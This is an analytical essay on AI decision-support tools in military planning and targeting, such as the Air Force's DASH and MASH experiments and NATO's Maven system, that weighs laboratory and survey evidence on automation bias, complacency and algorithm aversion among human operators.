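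In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools for three tasks in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended ways to act on a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of doing so, and a third added supporting forces to complete the plan. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that Space Force members also took part and that four allied nations observed.

When software tools work in sequence, one tool can pass its mistakes to the next. If the first mistakes a farm truck for a rocket launcher, the second may recommend a suitable weapon for attacking it. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in making an executable plan. If software performed all 13, each step was right 97 per cent of the time, errors were independent and nobody corrected them, only about 67 per cent of plans would be free of error. This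 is a rough illustration, because later steps might catch some earlier mistakes, but it shows why a good result on one step is weak evidence that the whole process is reliable.

The evidence from MASH is still thin. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund says that data analysis is continuing and that early trends resemble the previous results. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time, though the team had also had a week's practice. The operators were also the expert evaluators, and the developers sat directly behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. This is a good way to improve a tool, but it makes the operators' evaluations less independent.

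In the July 2026 round, a Space Force member led a crew. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026) describes tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. The experimenters compared baseline runs with runs using the companies' software, and the rules of engagement could change during the scenario. Henley gives no figures. Elizabeth Frost, who led the work for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed human-machine team can free up operators' cognitive resources. Whether this makes the team safer depends on how operators use those resources. They could examine each plan more closely or, as Sochia's team seems to have done, take on more taskings.

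### Twenty soldiers and more than two thousand

The best-known claim about saving staff, which predates DASH, compares about 20 people using Maven with the cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS says the comparison comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024 and calls it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. But CSIS quotes Probasco for it, so its article does not independently confirm the claim.

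Probasco does not say how anyone measured the two cells' performance. The measure might have been targets processed per hour or minutes from detection to strike, and the cells could be equal on one and differ widely on the other. She also does not compare how often they misidentified a target or harmed civilians.

It is also unclear who the 20 include. At least 21 companies helped to develop Maven, and their engineers worked next to soldiers during exercises, teaching them to use the system and collecting complaints. If the count leaves these engineers out, it understates the labour involved. A cell also depends on people elsewhere who maintain its data and software, and a fair comparison would count such people both for 2003 and for the exercises, or for neither.

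Even if a saving on this scale is real, some of it would presumably have occurred without AI marking possible targets. Maven also replaced manual transfers and gave the Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes easy access to satellite images, which they had lacked.

Probasco mainly studied how the Army had developed the system and treated its performance as background. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended an exercise in June 2023. The study arose from a collaboration with the Corps, which also supplied data from Maven. The collaboration gave her access that few outsiders have, but the Corps had reason to want its project to look successful.

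Her most useful evidence about complacency has attracted less attention than the staff numbers. Operators in the exercises deliberately switched off algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy. On one occasion, soldiers saw an algorithm perform worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Both are examples of calibrated trust, but they cover only failures that soldiers noticed, and nobody reports how many they missed. The improvement also depended on having access to the developers.

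### NATO's adoption of Maven

NATO has its own version of Maven for the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, which is responsible for the alliance's military operations. The system's main exercise in 2025 was STEADFAST DUEL, held from 22 to 29 October. According to the UK Defence Journal (2025), NATO's three joint force commands trained together for the first time, and air operations centres in Spain, Germany and Norway took part. The NCIA, NATO's communications and information agency, describes Maven as the exercise's "primary platform for warfighting integration". Overt Defense (2025) also reports plans to experiment during the exercise with a command system that used large language models.

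STEADFAST DETERRENCE followed in May 2026. It lasted about a week and a half and focused on the Arctic and the High North, according to Ukrinform's *NATO concludes Steadfast Deterrence 2026 exercise in Europe* (2026). Staff from all 32 member states took part, and the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes* (2026) describes it as an excellent opportunity for them to practise with Maven.

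Maven also helped to run the exercise. In the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the centre's commander, Major General Ruprecht von Butler, says his staff tested functions that automated the scripting and the opposing forces' responses. These functions could let the organisers stage more varied exercises with fewer people. Running an exercise is a different job from advising a commander, so success at it does not show that commanders decide better with Maven.

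NATO declared that Maven had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. The system had met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, and NATO's accreditation board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Janes (2026) reports that more than 50 applications were built within Maven and deployed during 2025. The declaration means that NATO headquarters may use Maven in operations, but a system can meet such requirements without anyone having measured how often its users accept a wrong recommendation.

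The system can run AI models from different developers, including France's Mistral AI and the American company Meta. Allies could therefore check the same target with different models, though they would still share the platform and much of the input data.

### Planning with the network intact

The accounts of DASH and MASH describe no run in which the organisers cut communications or removed a headquarters and then measured how well the rest carried on. DASH 3 came closest, because operators had to find new bases for aircraft after an attack, but the damage was part of the on-screen problem and did not affect their own network. Scarlet Dragon used live units and real ammunition in its later stages, but the staffing comparison concerns a cell with access to satellite data and to its developers.

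STEADFAST DUEL distributed command across several sites, but Vanderostyne remarked that participants in such exercises would have decided differently under jamming, which implies that their communications links mostly held. Armed forces may have run harsher trials and kept the results secret. The published DASH figures support the claim that software can help a small staff produce plans quickly, but they don't show whether allied units with such software would keep fighting effectively after losing contact.

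The Air Force could use DASH to study both resilience and complacency, because its own staff write the scenarios. They could randomly assign crews to work by hand or with software on local equipment, then cut the link to higher headquarters halfway through. They could also plant errors in a few of the software's recommendations, such as an infrared weapon assigned to a target under cloud, and record what each operator decided and whether he or she opened the weather report before approving the plan. The crews working by hand would provide the comparison that matters most to a commander, since the alternative to imperfect software may be a tired captain planning by hand.

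Other services would also have to learn of the results. CSIS cites an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit body, which found "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned" in the Pentagon's effort to connect its command systems.

Ohlund told Henley that the Air Force is moving towards complex, ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These problems will resemble war more closely but will make complacency harder to detect, because assessors may disagree about whether a crew was wrong to follow the software.

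## Laboratory experiments on attention and automation failure

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answer and decides when the machine will fail, and so can count how many of its errors people catch. The published accounts of DASH lack this figure. Psychologists have run such experiments since the early 1990s, many with students at simulated flight controls. The tasks are much simpler than planning an air strike, which makes it clear whether a participant was wrong to follow the software.

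### How attention moves away from a machine that rarely fails

Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias as separate problems. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both problems and explained both largely by attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention.

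A sergeant might fly one drone by hand while software scans the video from a second for vehicles. His own drone drifts off course within seconds if he neglects it, but he can usually ignore the second video without consequence because the software finds the vehicles without him. Each glance at that video reduces his control of his own drone and nearly always confirms what the software has already marked. He therefore looks less often, and as the software keeps working, another glance seems even less worthwhile. This can happen even if he isn't lazy and never decided to trust the software. When the software finally misses a launcher, he is looking at the other screen.

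Parasuraman and Manzey describe a feedback loop in which uneventful experience strengthens this habit and a failure with noticeable consequences weakens it. This correction may work poorly in war, because an operator who approves a strike on a building 40 kilometres away may learn weeks later, or never, that the software had misidentified it.

Attention can also fail while a person is looking at the right screen. Someone who acts on wrong advice may never have opened the display that contradicts it, may have read the display and discounted it, or may have looked at the display without taking it in. Making a second camera feed quicker to open helps only people who would otherwise not have opened it.

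Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to detect any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

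After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine had variable reliability. Because some of the constant routines had low reliability, the result suggests that consistent performance may be enough to make people complacent, even when that performance is poor.

Participants who only had to monitor the automation detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see for anyone who was looking. This casts doubt on the hope that a small staff with software can replace a large one, because cutting staff gives each remaining person more tasks to do at once.

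*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* offers some theoretical support. It presents a computer model, built from simple connected units, that reproduces the basic complacency effect and the influence of variable reliability and task complexity. The model shows that complacency can be explained without assuming laziness or poor character, although fitting known results does not prove that people's minds work the same way.

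### Missed events and wrong directives

*Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, had 80 students fly eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 such events to respond to or check.

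Half the students also had an "automated monitoring aid", which announced events and gave directives on how to respond. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. Skitka had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake but that the gauges and the map were always right, so anyone who checked them could have avoided every error.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. These effects are large, even though the students knew that the aid could make mistakes and had the correct information on the same screen.

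The aid nevertheless improved overall performance. Students with it handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the published article, reports that participants without automation out-performed those with it. That is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed, where the NASA report's figures imply about 11.8 correct responses without the aid and 5.6 with it. On the other 88 events, the aid raised correct responses from 71.85 to 83.03.

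So the aid gained about 11 correct responses and lost about six. The students were better off with it if all errors are equally serious, but worse off if an error on one of the 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary error. An armed force cannot decide whether to use a human-machine team from its average accuracy alone, because a missed gauge reading and a strike on a family car each count as one error.

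The workload results fit the attention account less well. If the aid had freed the students' attention for other work, they should have steered better, but their steering did not differ significantly. They also did not find the work easier or report making less effort. Perhaps the steering measure was too variable to show a modest gain. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that operators will automatically use the time an AI tool saves to examine its recommendations.

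The students' stated trust was also a poor guide to their behaviour. The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but students guessed on average that it had announced only about 81 per cent, so they underestimated the aid while relying on it too much. Students who said afterwards that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks tended to follow more of its wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.66. It is unclear which caused which, because a student who had stopped checking might well describe the aid that way later.

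### Simulated targeting and missile control

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, used a task closer to the work of a targeting cell. Eighteen participants chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. Some automated aids only organised the relevant information, while others recommended a decision. The experimenters also varied the aids' reliability.

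Reliable aids made people faster. When the more reliable aids made mistakes, participants' accuracy fell further if the aid recommended a decision than if it only organised information. With the less reliable aids, mistakes by either type reduced accuracy. A person who receives sorted information still has to compare the options and may notice that something is wrong, whereas a recommendation lets them skip the comparison. The experiment gives some reason to check Maven's ranking of weapons more carefully than its map of combined sources, though 18 participants are a small basis for a rule about military software.

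Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied how many missiles one person can supervise. For *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), she and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 Navy personnel monitor 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, performance and awareness of the situation dropped significantly. The results suggested that performance declines markedly once operators are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

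An overloaded operator is not necessarily complacent, because he or she may want to check but have no time. The two problems can look the same in a record of approved strikes, but they call for different measures. If the operator is overloaded, commanders have to reduce the number of missiles or add a person, and telling operators to be more vigilant will achieve little. The study also gives a practical limit for the small teams that AI is supposed to make possible, since staff who are always busy in routine conditions have no spare attention when the software fails.

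### Newer reviews and language models

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies but considered research on automation bias in modern AI-supported workplaces limited. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, highlights a finding from meta-analysis that people and AI together tend to make worse judgements and decisions than the AI alone, but gain from working together when they create content.

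That finding undermines the assumption that a person plus a good system must be safer than the system alone. The person adds something only if he or she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones better than chance. The finding does not make human checks useless, however. People can lower a good system's average performance by overruling correct advice as well as by letting errors pass, and an average gives no extra weight to the few errors that kill someone.

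Language models could make errors harder to notice because their explanations are as fluent for wrong answers as for right ones. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors trained in the use of AI six written cases with a language model's suggestions. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group's diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower.

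The doctors' training evidently did not protect them fully. It is less certain how much the wrong suggestions misled them, because the comparison group received correct ones. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the help those correct suggestions gave, and only a group working without AI could separate the two effects. A staff officer who reads a model's proposed plan faces a similar task, but usually has less chance of finding out later what the right answer was.

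### A thousand recommendations

Better software can reduce total errors even when people check it less. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, of which a share *r* is right, and the operator catches a share *d* of the wrong ones. The number of errors that get through is then 1,000 × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*).

An aid that is right 95 per cent of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and an operator who catches 80 per cent of them misses 10. If a new version is right 99 per cent of the time, it makes only 10 errors, but an operator who has relaxed and catches 30 per cent of them misses seven. The number of missed errors falls from 10 to seven, although each error is three and a half times as likely to be missed.

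| Recommendations that are right | Errors the operator catches | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 50 | 10 |
| 99% | 30% | 10 | 7 |
| 99% | None | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 30% | 50 | 35 |
| 90% | 30% | 100 | 70 |
| 90% | 80% | 100 | 20 |

In this example the new version does no worse than the old one even if the operator catches no errors. A commander who looks only at the total might reasonably conclude that the operator is no longer worth the delay. Relaxed checking can even have an advantage, because careful operators also reject some correct recommendations. An operator who wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the older aid's correct recommendations would lose 47 or 48 good ones to catch 40 bad ones.

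Checking the better aid less carefully stops working when conditions change faster than the operator's habits. If the enemy adopts new camouflage and the aid's accuracy drops to 95 per cent, an operator who still catches only 30 per cent of its errors misses 35 in every 1,000 cases. At 90 per cent accuracy, that operator misses 70, while one who had stayed careful would miss 20. A good record in peacetime exercises can therefore leave a unit badly prepared for the first week of a war.

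It can also fail if the errors that remain are the worst ones. Suppose that five of the older aid's 50 errors would each kill civilians and the other 45 would each waste a drone flight. The careful operator lets through one of the five deadly errors on average. If the new version eliminates 40 of the less serious errors but none of the deadly ones, the relaxed operator lets through three or four deadly errors, even though the total number of errors that get through falls from 10 to seven. This could easily happen, since developers have the most examples of common mistakes, while a farm truck that looks like a rocket launcher may appear only a few times in the training images.

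A lower error rate may also fail to reduce the total number of errors if a unit works faster. At seven errors per 1,000 recommendations, a unit makes 10 errors again once it processes about 1,430 recommendations in the time it used to take for 1,000. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the additional strikes achieve.

Finally, the calculation treats errors as evenly spread. A faulty map update might instead produce all 10 wrong recommendations in the same village on the same afternoon. An operator who misses the first will probably miss the rest for the same reason, though noticing it could allow the operator to stop the other nine.

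### Instructions, reminders and a second person

Telling people to be careful is the easiest remedy, and it had mixed results in Skitka's second experiment. She recruited 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in 48 pairs. All had an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. The instructor told one group that they could verify the aid's directives and another that they must. For the third group, the instructor also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

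The explanation reduced the number of wrong directives that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, about a third. Neither the order to verify nor the word on the screen had a reliable effect. Nothing in the experiment reduced the number of missed events. This is plausible, because a wrong directive gives people something to check, but when the aid gives no directive, they have no reason to look at a particular gauge.

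Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's figures support this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-informed group followed more than two wrong directives out of six. But a brief explanation that removes a third of such errors is worth giving, because it takes a few minutes and adds no workload during an operation.

It is more troubling that the second crew member did not help, because armed forces often rely on a second signature. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped to watch for events and also solved two-digit multiplication problems. Complacency develops when people have competing work like this. Skitka also cites earlier research on "social loafing", in which people made more than twice as many errors on a watching task in groups of three as they did alone. A second officer who glances at a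 target between other duties may add little protection, and the first may check less carefully because someone else must still sign.

Reminders do not seem to work much better outside the laboratory. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver was watching a film and had ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel. After further crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software to make the alerts more prominent. The US road safety agency opened a new investigation the following April, and it was still unclear how well the changes worked when Kahn and colleagues wrote.

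### Practising with failures

People seem to learn more from experiencing an automation failure than from being warned about one. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some had encountered rare failures of the aid during training. The experimenters measured checking directly by recording how much of the relevant information each participant opened before accepting a diagnosis.

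Participants who had experienced failures of the aid in training checked significantly more, though still not always enough. Some who checked too little followed a wrong diagnosis, while others avoided this by luck. Training with failures mainly requires time and the work of building realistic failures into a simulator. But a trainee who sees the aid fail in every session may reject it when it is right.

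Which failures trainees see presumably matters as much as how many they see. If the software mislabels objects only in snow during training, trainees may learn to distrust it in snow but still accept a wrong label on a clear day. The training failures would have to resemble those that occur in service, so developers would need to disclose those failures and update the training when a new version fails differently.

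### Showing uncertainty and reasoning

Showing people how confident a system is can help them decide when to check it. McGuirl and Sarter tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006). Thirty flight instructors dealt with icing in a simulator, using an aid that recommended what to do. Half also saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence. These pilots had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse an initial decision that turned out to be wrong.

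The remedy works only if the confidence figure is accurate. If a model reports 95 per cent confidence both when it correctly identifies a launcher and when it mistakes a truck for one, the display makes the operator more likely to accept the mistake. Such confident mistakes are especially likely after the enemy has changed its equipment or tried to deceive the model. The figure also takes time to read, and an operator who sees "95 per cent" on nearly every target may soon stop reading it.

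Explaining the system's reasoning is a more ambitious remedy. Tong argues that a useful explanation should cover the reason for a result, the system's limitations and the division of responsibility. For example, an aid might display a note that it flagged an object because the object is unusual, but that it tends to overreact to noise in this type of data. This would alert the operator to a specific possible error. However, this is a proposal, and an explanation can also persuade someone to accept a bad recommendation, particularly when a language model writes it in confident prose.

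The targeting simulation by Rovira and colleagues suggests a simpler option, in which a system could let the operator inspect the two camera images and the radar track behind a recommendation. This takes longer than reading a confidence figure, so a unit would have to reserve it for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

### Returning work to the operator

In the 1993 experiments, people noticed more failures when the machine's reliability kept changing. No army would deliberately make a targeting system unreliable to help operators notice failures. A more acceptable method is to return the task to a person from time to time. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have established that intermittent manual control can prevent complacency, and the model reproduces the effect.

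For a targeting cell, this could mean that staff search one sector of the video by hand for ten minutes in every hour. They could then compare what they found with what the software had marked. The practice would also preserve their ability to work when the software is down. But it brings back the workload that the software was supposed to remove, at least for those ten minutes, and switching may be dangerous in the middle of an attack. Commanders would need to schedule it for quiet periods or training.

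### Deciding before seeing the advice

Operators who must record their own judgement first cannot simply adopt the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this requirement in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways of interrupting quick acceptance: making people wait for the AI's advice, and showing it only on request. In an experiment with 199 participants, these methods together reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Soldiers given a choice might also prefer a convenient tool to a slower one.

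The method can also push people towards algorithm aversion. In other laboratory experiments, participants who had already committed to an answer often ignored an aid's better one. Whether the benefit outweighs this risk depends partly on what happens after the operator and the aid disagree. Operators will often keep their first answer if they can do so with one click, but having to look at the evidence again gives them a chance to correct the machine's error or their own.

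At the US Army leaders' goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, spending 30 seconds on each first judgement would add more than eight person-hours of work every hour, about 40 per cent of the time available to a 20-person cell. Requiring a first judgement makes more sense for strikes near civilians than for dismissing every detection in an empty field.

### Students, short sessions and frequent failures

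Skitka's participants were students earning course credit, and their mistakes harmed no one. Trained operators might take more care and know more about the task. However, Skitka reports that a companion study also found automation bias in two-person crews of pilots, so expertise does not seem to remove the problem. Experiments with West Point cadets use participants who are closer to military operators, but these also take place without an enemy.

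Kahn and colleagues note that time limits, difficulty, workload and stress can each make automation bias worse or reduce it. A frightened soldier might rely more heavily on the machine's answer than a student would, or might examine it more closely. An hour-long university experiment cannot establish which is more common.

It is similarly uncertain how well results from short sessions apply to long use. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found complacency after about 20 minutes, but soldiers may work with the same system for years. In that time they could learn where it is weak, as the Maven operators did when they switched off algorithms that had become less accurate, or they could go so long without seeing a serious failure that they hardly check it any more.

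Failures also come much more often in these experiments than they would in a good operational system. Skitka's aid failed about once every five and a half minutes. Experimenters have little choice, since an aid that failed once in 1,000 recommendations would produce only about eight failures among 80 students who saw 100 recommendations each. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues addressed part of the problem in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* by studying the first failure after an aid had repeatedly worked correctly, and they distinguished wrong advice from missing advice. Operators of a mature system, who rarely see failures, would probably catch a smaller share of them than students who see one every few minutes, but no catch rate from these experiments can be applied directly to a battlefield.

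Students in Skitka's experiments also had a gauge that was always right, unlike a Patriot crew with a few seconds to decide whether a radar track is a missile. Even if the crew checks everything it can, the second source may be as doubtful as the first.

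## Experiments on AI advice in military decisions

Political scientists and psychologists have also studied how people use machine advice in tasks closer to military work than watching gauges, such as telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Some studies recruited cadets, officers and soldiers. These experiments record which advice people accept, but not what they look at before accepting it, so they are better evidence on automation bias and algorithm aversion than on complacency. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, people abandon correct judgements because a machine disagrees, and in others they are reluctant to take a machine's advice at all.

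### Friendly or hostile aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to answer, and some of the aircraft's features were partly or entirely hidden.

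After giving a first answer, most respondents received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether they described this adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and whether the advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, respondents received no advice and their first answer was final.

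Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overrate it, and people who know a lot to judge it better. They combined a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience into an index of "AI background". The estimated probability of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz describes this as a case of a little knowledge being dangerous.

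Here, "little knowledge" means about average knowledge. Respondents were most inclined to switch to follow the AI when they scored near the mean, which was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. There is far less data at high scores, because three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31.

The measure also treats a respondent who corrected an error the same as one who gave up a correct answer, and about half of the advice was right. The curve therefore shows who changed their minds, which is weaker evidence than a count of people misled. Some evidence suggests that knowledge of AI also improved judgement. Among respondents with the least confidence in their own ability at the task, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's corrections, and accuracy rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

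People's skill at the task mattered about as much as their knowledge of AI. Respondents who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing loses nothing on average by taking advice, so much of the switching in this survey may have been sensible.

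### Cadets and civilians of the same age

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where respondents could check the advice against the picture.

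Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of these rounds, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. The two groups hardly differed in what the study counts as rejecting correct advice, at 45.1 per cent for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets. In a second analysis, which adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background, the estimated probability of following wrong advice was 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.

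The second pair of figures is about twice as high as the first because it has a different denominator. The first figures, 9.0 and 3.9 per cent, are shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. The second, adjusted figures come only from the 870 rounds across both groups in which the advice was wrong. About half of the advice was wrong, so halving the first denominators gives almost the same figures as the second pair, without any adjustment.

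| Rounds counted | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All easy rounds with AI advice | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) | 20 of 516 (3.9%) |
| Rounds with wrong advice (estimated as half) | 143 of 796 (18.0%) | 20 of 258 (7.8%) |
| Rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right first answer (estimated range) | 18% to 36% | 8% to 16% |

The last row comes closest to measuring how often an operator who has correctly identified an aircraft changes the answer because the machine disagrees, which is what a commander would want to know. These rates depend on how many first answers were right. They equal the rates in the row above if all were right, and are double those rates if only half were, as with pure guessing. The cadets do better than the public on all of these measures, but an error rate of 3.9 per cent understates how easily wrong advice swayed them.

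### The advice that people supposedly rejected

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both the public and the cadets rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The published counts do not support this. The public received correct advice in about half of their 1,592 rounds, or 796, and the study records 718 cases of algorithm aversion. But correct advice contradicts a person only when their first answer was wrong. If all 718 cases were real rejections, members of the public must have started with the wrong answer in at least 90 per cent of the rounds with correct advice, whereas guessing would have made them wrong in 50 per cent. For the cadets, the figure would be 229 of about 258 rounds, or 89 per cent, although they got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right.

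The counts therefore almost certainly include many rounds in which the respondent gave the right answer, the AI agreed, and the respondent kept it, and these rounds are not evidence of aversion. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, correct advice contradicted them in only about 59 rounds, and they accepted roughly half of those corrections. A few more or fewer wrong first answers would change this estimate noticeably. The estimate would still mean that the cadets rejected a fair number of useful corrections, but it gives no reason to think that aversion was the larger problem or that it was equally common in both groups.

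Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that even a respondent who genuinely refuses to switch may be confident in the first answer rather than distrustful of AI.

### Whether military education made the difference

The evidence that the cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice is stronger. In the adjusted analysis, their odds of following it were about 39 per cent of the public's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 19 to 81 per cent. The interval is wide partly because the cadets made only 20 such errors.

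Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the gap, while conceding that they cannot prove it. All West Point cadets learn about military technology and decision-making, and the academy teaches them to work with AI tools. They also expect to use such tools in combat. The cadets' response to information about testing fits this explanation. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (The study's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the contrast matters more than the levels.)

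The cadets gained nothing by trusting the "tested" label, because in this experiment the tested adviser was right no more often than the untested one. Paying attention to test results is a good habit for an officer, but a label helps an operator only if whoever wrote it had good evidence. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst also made little difference to the cadets, so some of what the study calls automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

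Several other factors could explain the gap. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students. The public sample came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one academy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 44.6 per cent completed the survey in return for a very small bonus in their course mark, and those who volunteered may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

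The surveys also took place in 2022 and 2025, and chatbots became widely used in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft from its shape is as hard as it was in 2022, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is right, but the experiment measures willingness to take advice from an AI, which may well have changed. They also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022. A new civilian sample in 2025 would have removed the problem.

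Skill is a simpler explanation than AI education. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent, and people who can see the right answer have less reason to change it. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five untimed rounds are a crude measure of skill, with only six possible scores, so the adjustment probably doesn't remove all of the difference in skill.

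The public scored 52 per cent on a two-choice task, barely better than chance, which also raises doubts about how hard they tried. When the AI's advice was wrong, someone who clicked at random both times would switch from the right answer to the wrong one in 25 per cent of rounds, and the study would count each switch as automation bias. If two in five members of the public had answered this way, they would account for 10 of the public's 18 percentage points of automation bias while ignoring the AI. There is no direct evidence that so many did, but even a smaller number would exaggerate the cadets' advantage.

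In the adjusted analysis, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which seems to contradict the curve in the larger survey. Both results can be right, because the adjusted analysis had far fewer observations and tested for a steady rise or fall, which would miss a curve that goes up and then down. But neither study shows that teaching people about AI reduces their errors.

The cadets had an advantage in this sample, but skill and effort explain it at least as well as lessons about AI do. If people resist wrong advice mainly because they can do the task themselves, practice in identifying aircraft or vehicles without software may help military operators resist it more than a course on how algorithms work.

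The experiment by Kahn and colleagues also could measure only commission errors, not omission errors, which were harder to reduce in Skitka's experiments on automation bias. Every round presented an aircraft to classify, so respondents never had to notice something the machine had missed, and in the condition without advice they had no chance to revise their answer.

Finally, the participants were cadets of about 22 who were not yet operators, and the survey took them a median of 12 minutes. A sergeant who has used the same targeting software for two years has seen more of its mistakes but has also had more practice approving its output. Kahn and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, members of other services and officers later in their careers.

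### The claim to be first

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". The claim is defensible if "direct" means counting how often military participants accept wrong advice, because Cummings and Guerlain's earlier study of Navy personnel examined workload, and surveys of American officers and cadets measured attitudes. But research on automated aids in aviation and military command goes back decades, and political scientists could easily have missed a small earlier experiment with military participants, so "among the first" would be safer.

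*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on 2 July, tested a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduces (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations to the system reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of its recommendations.

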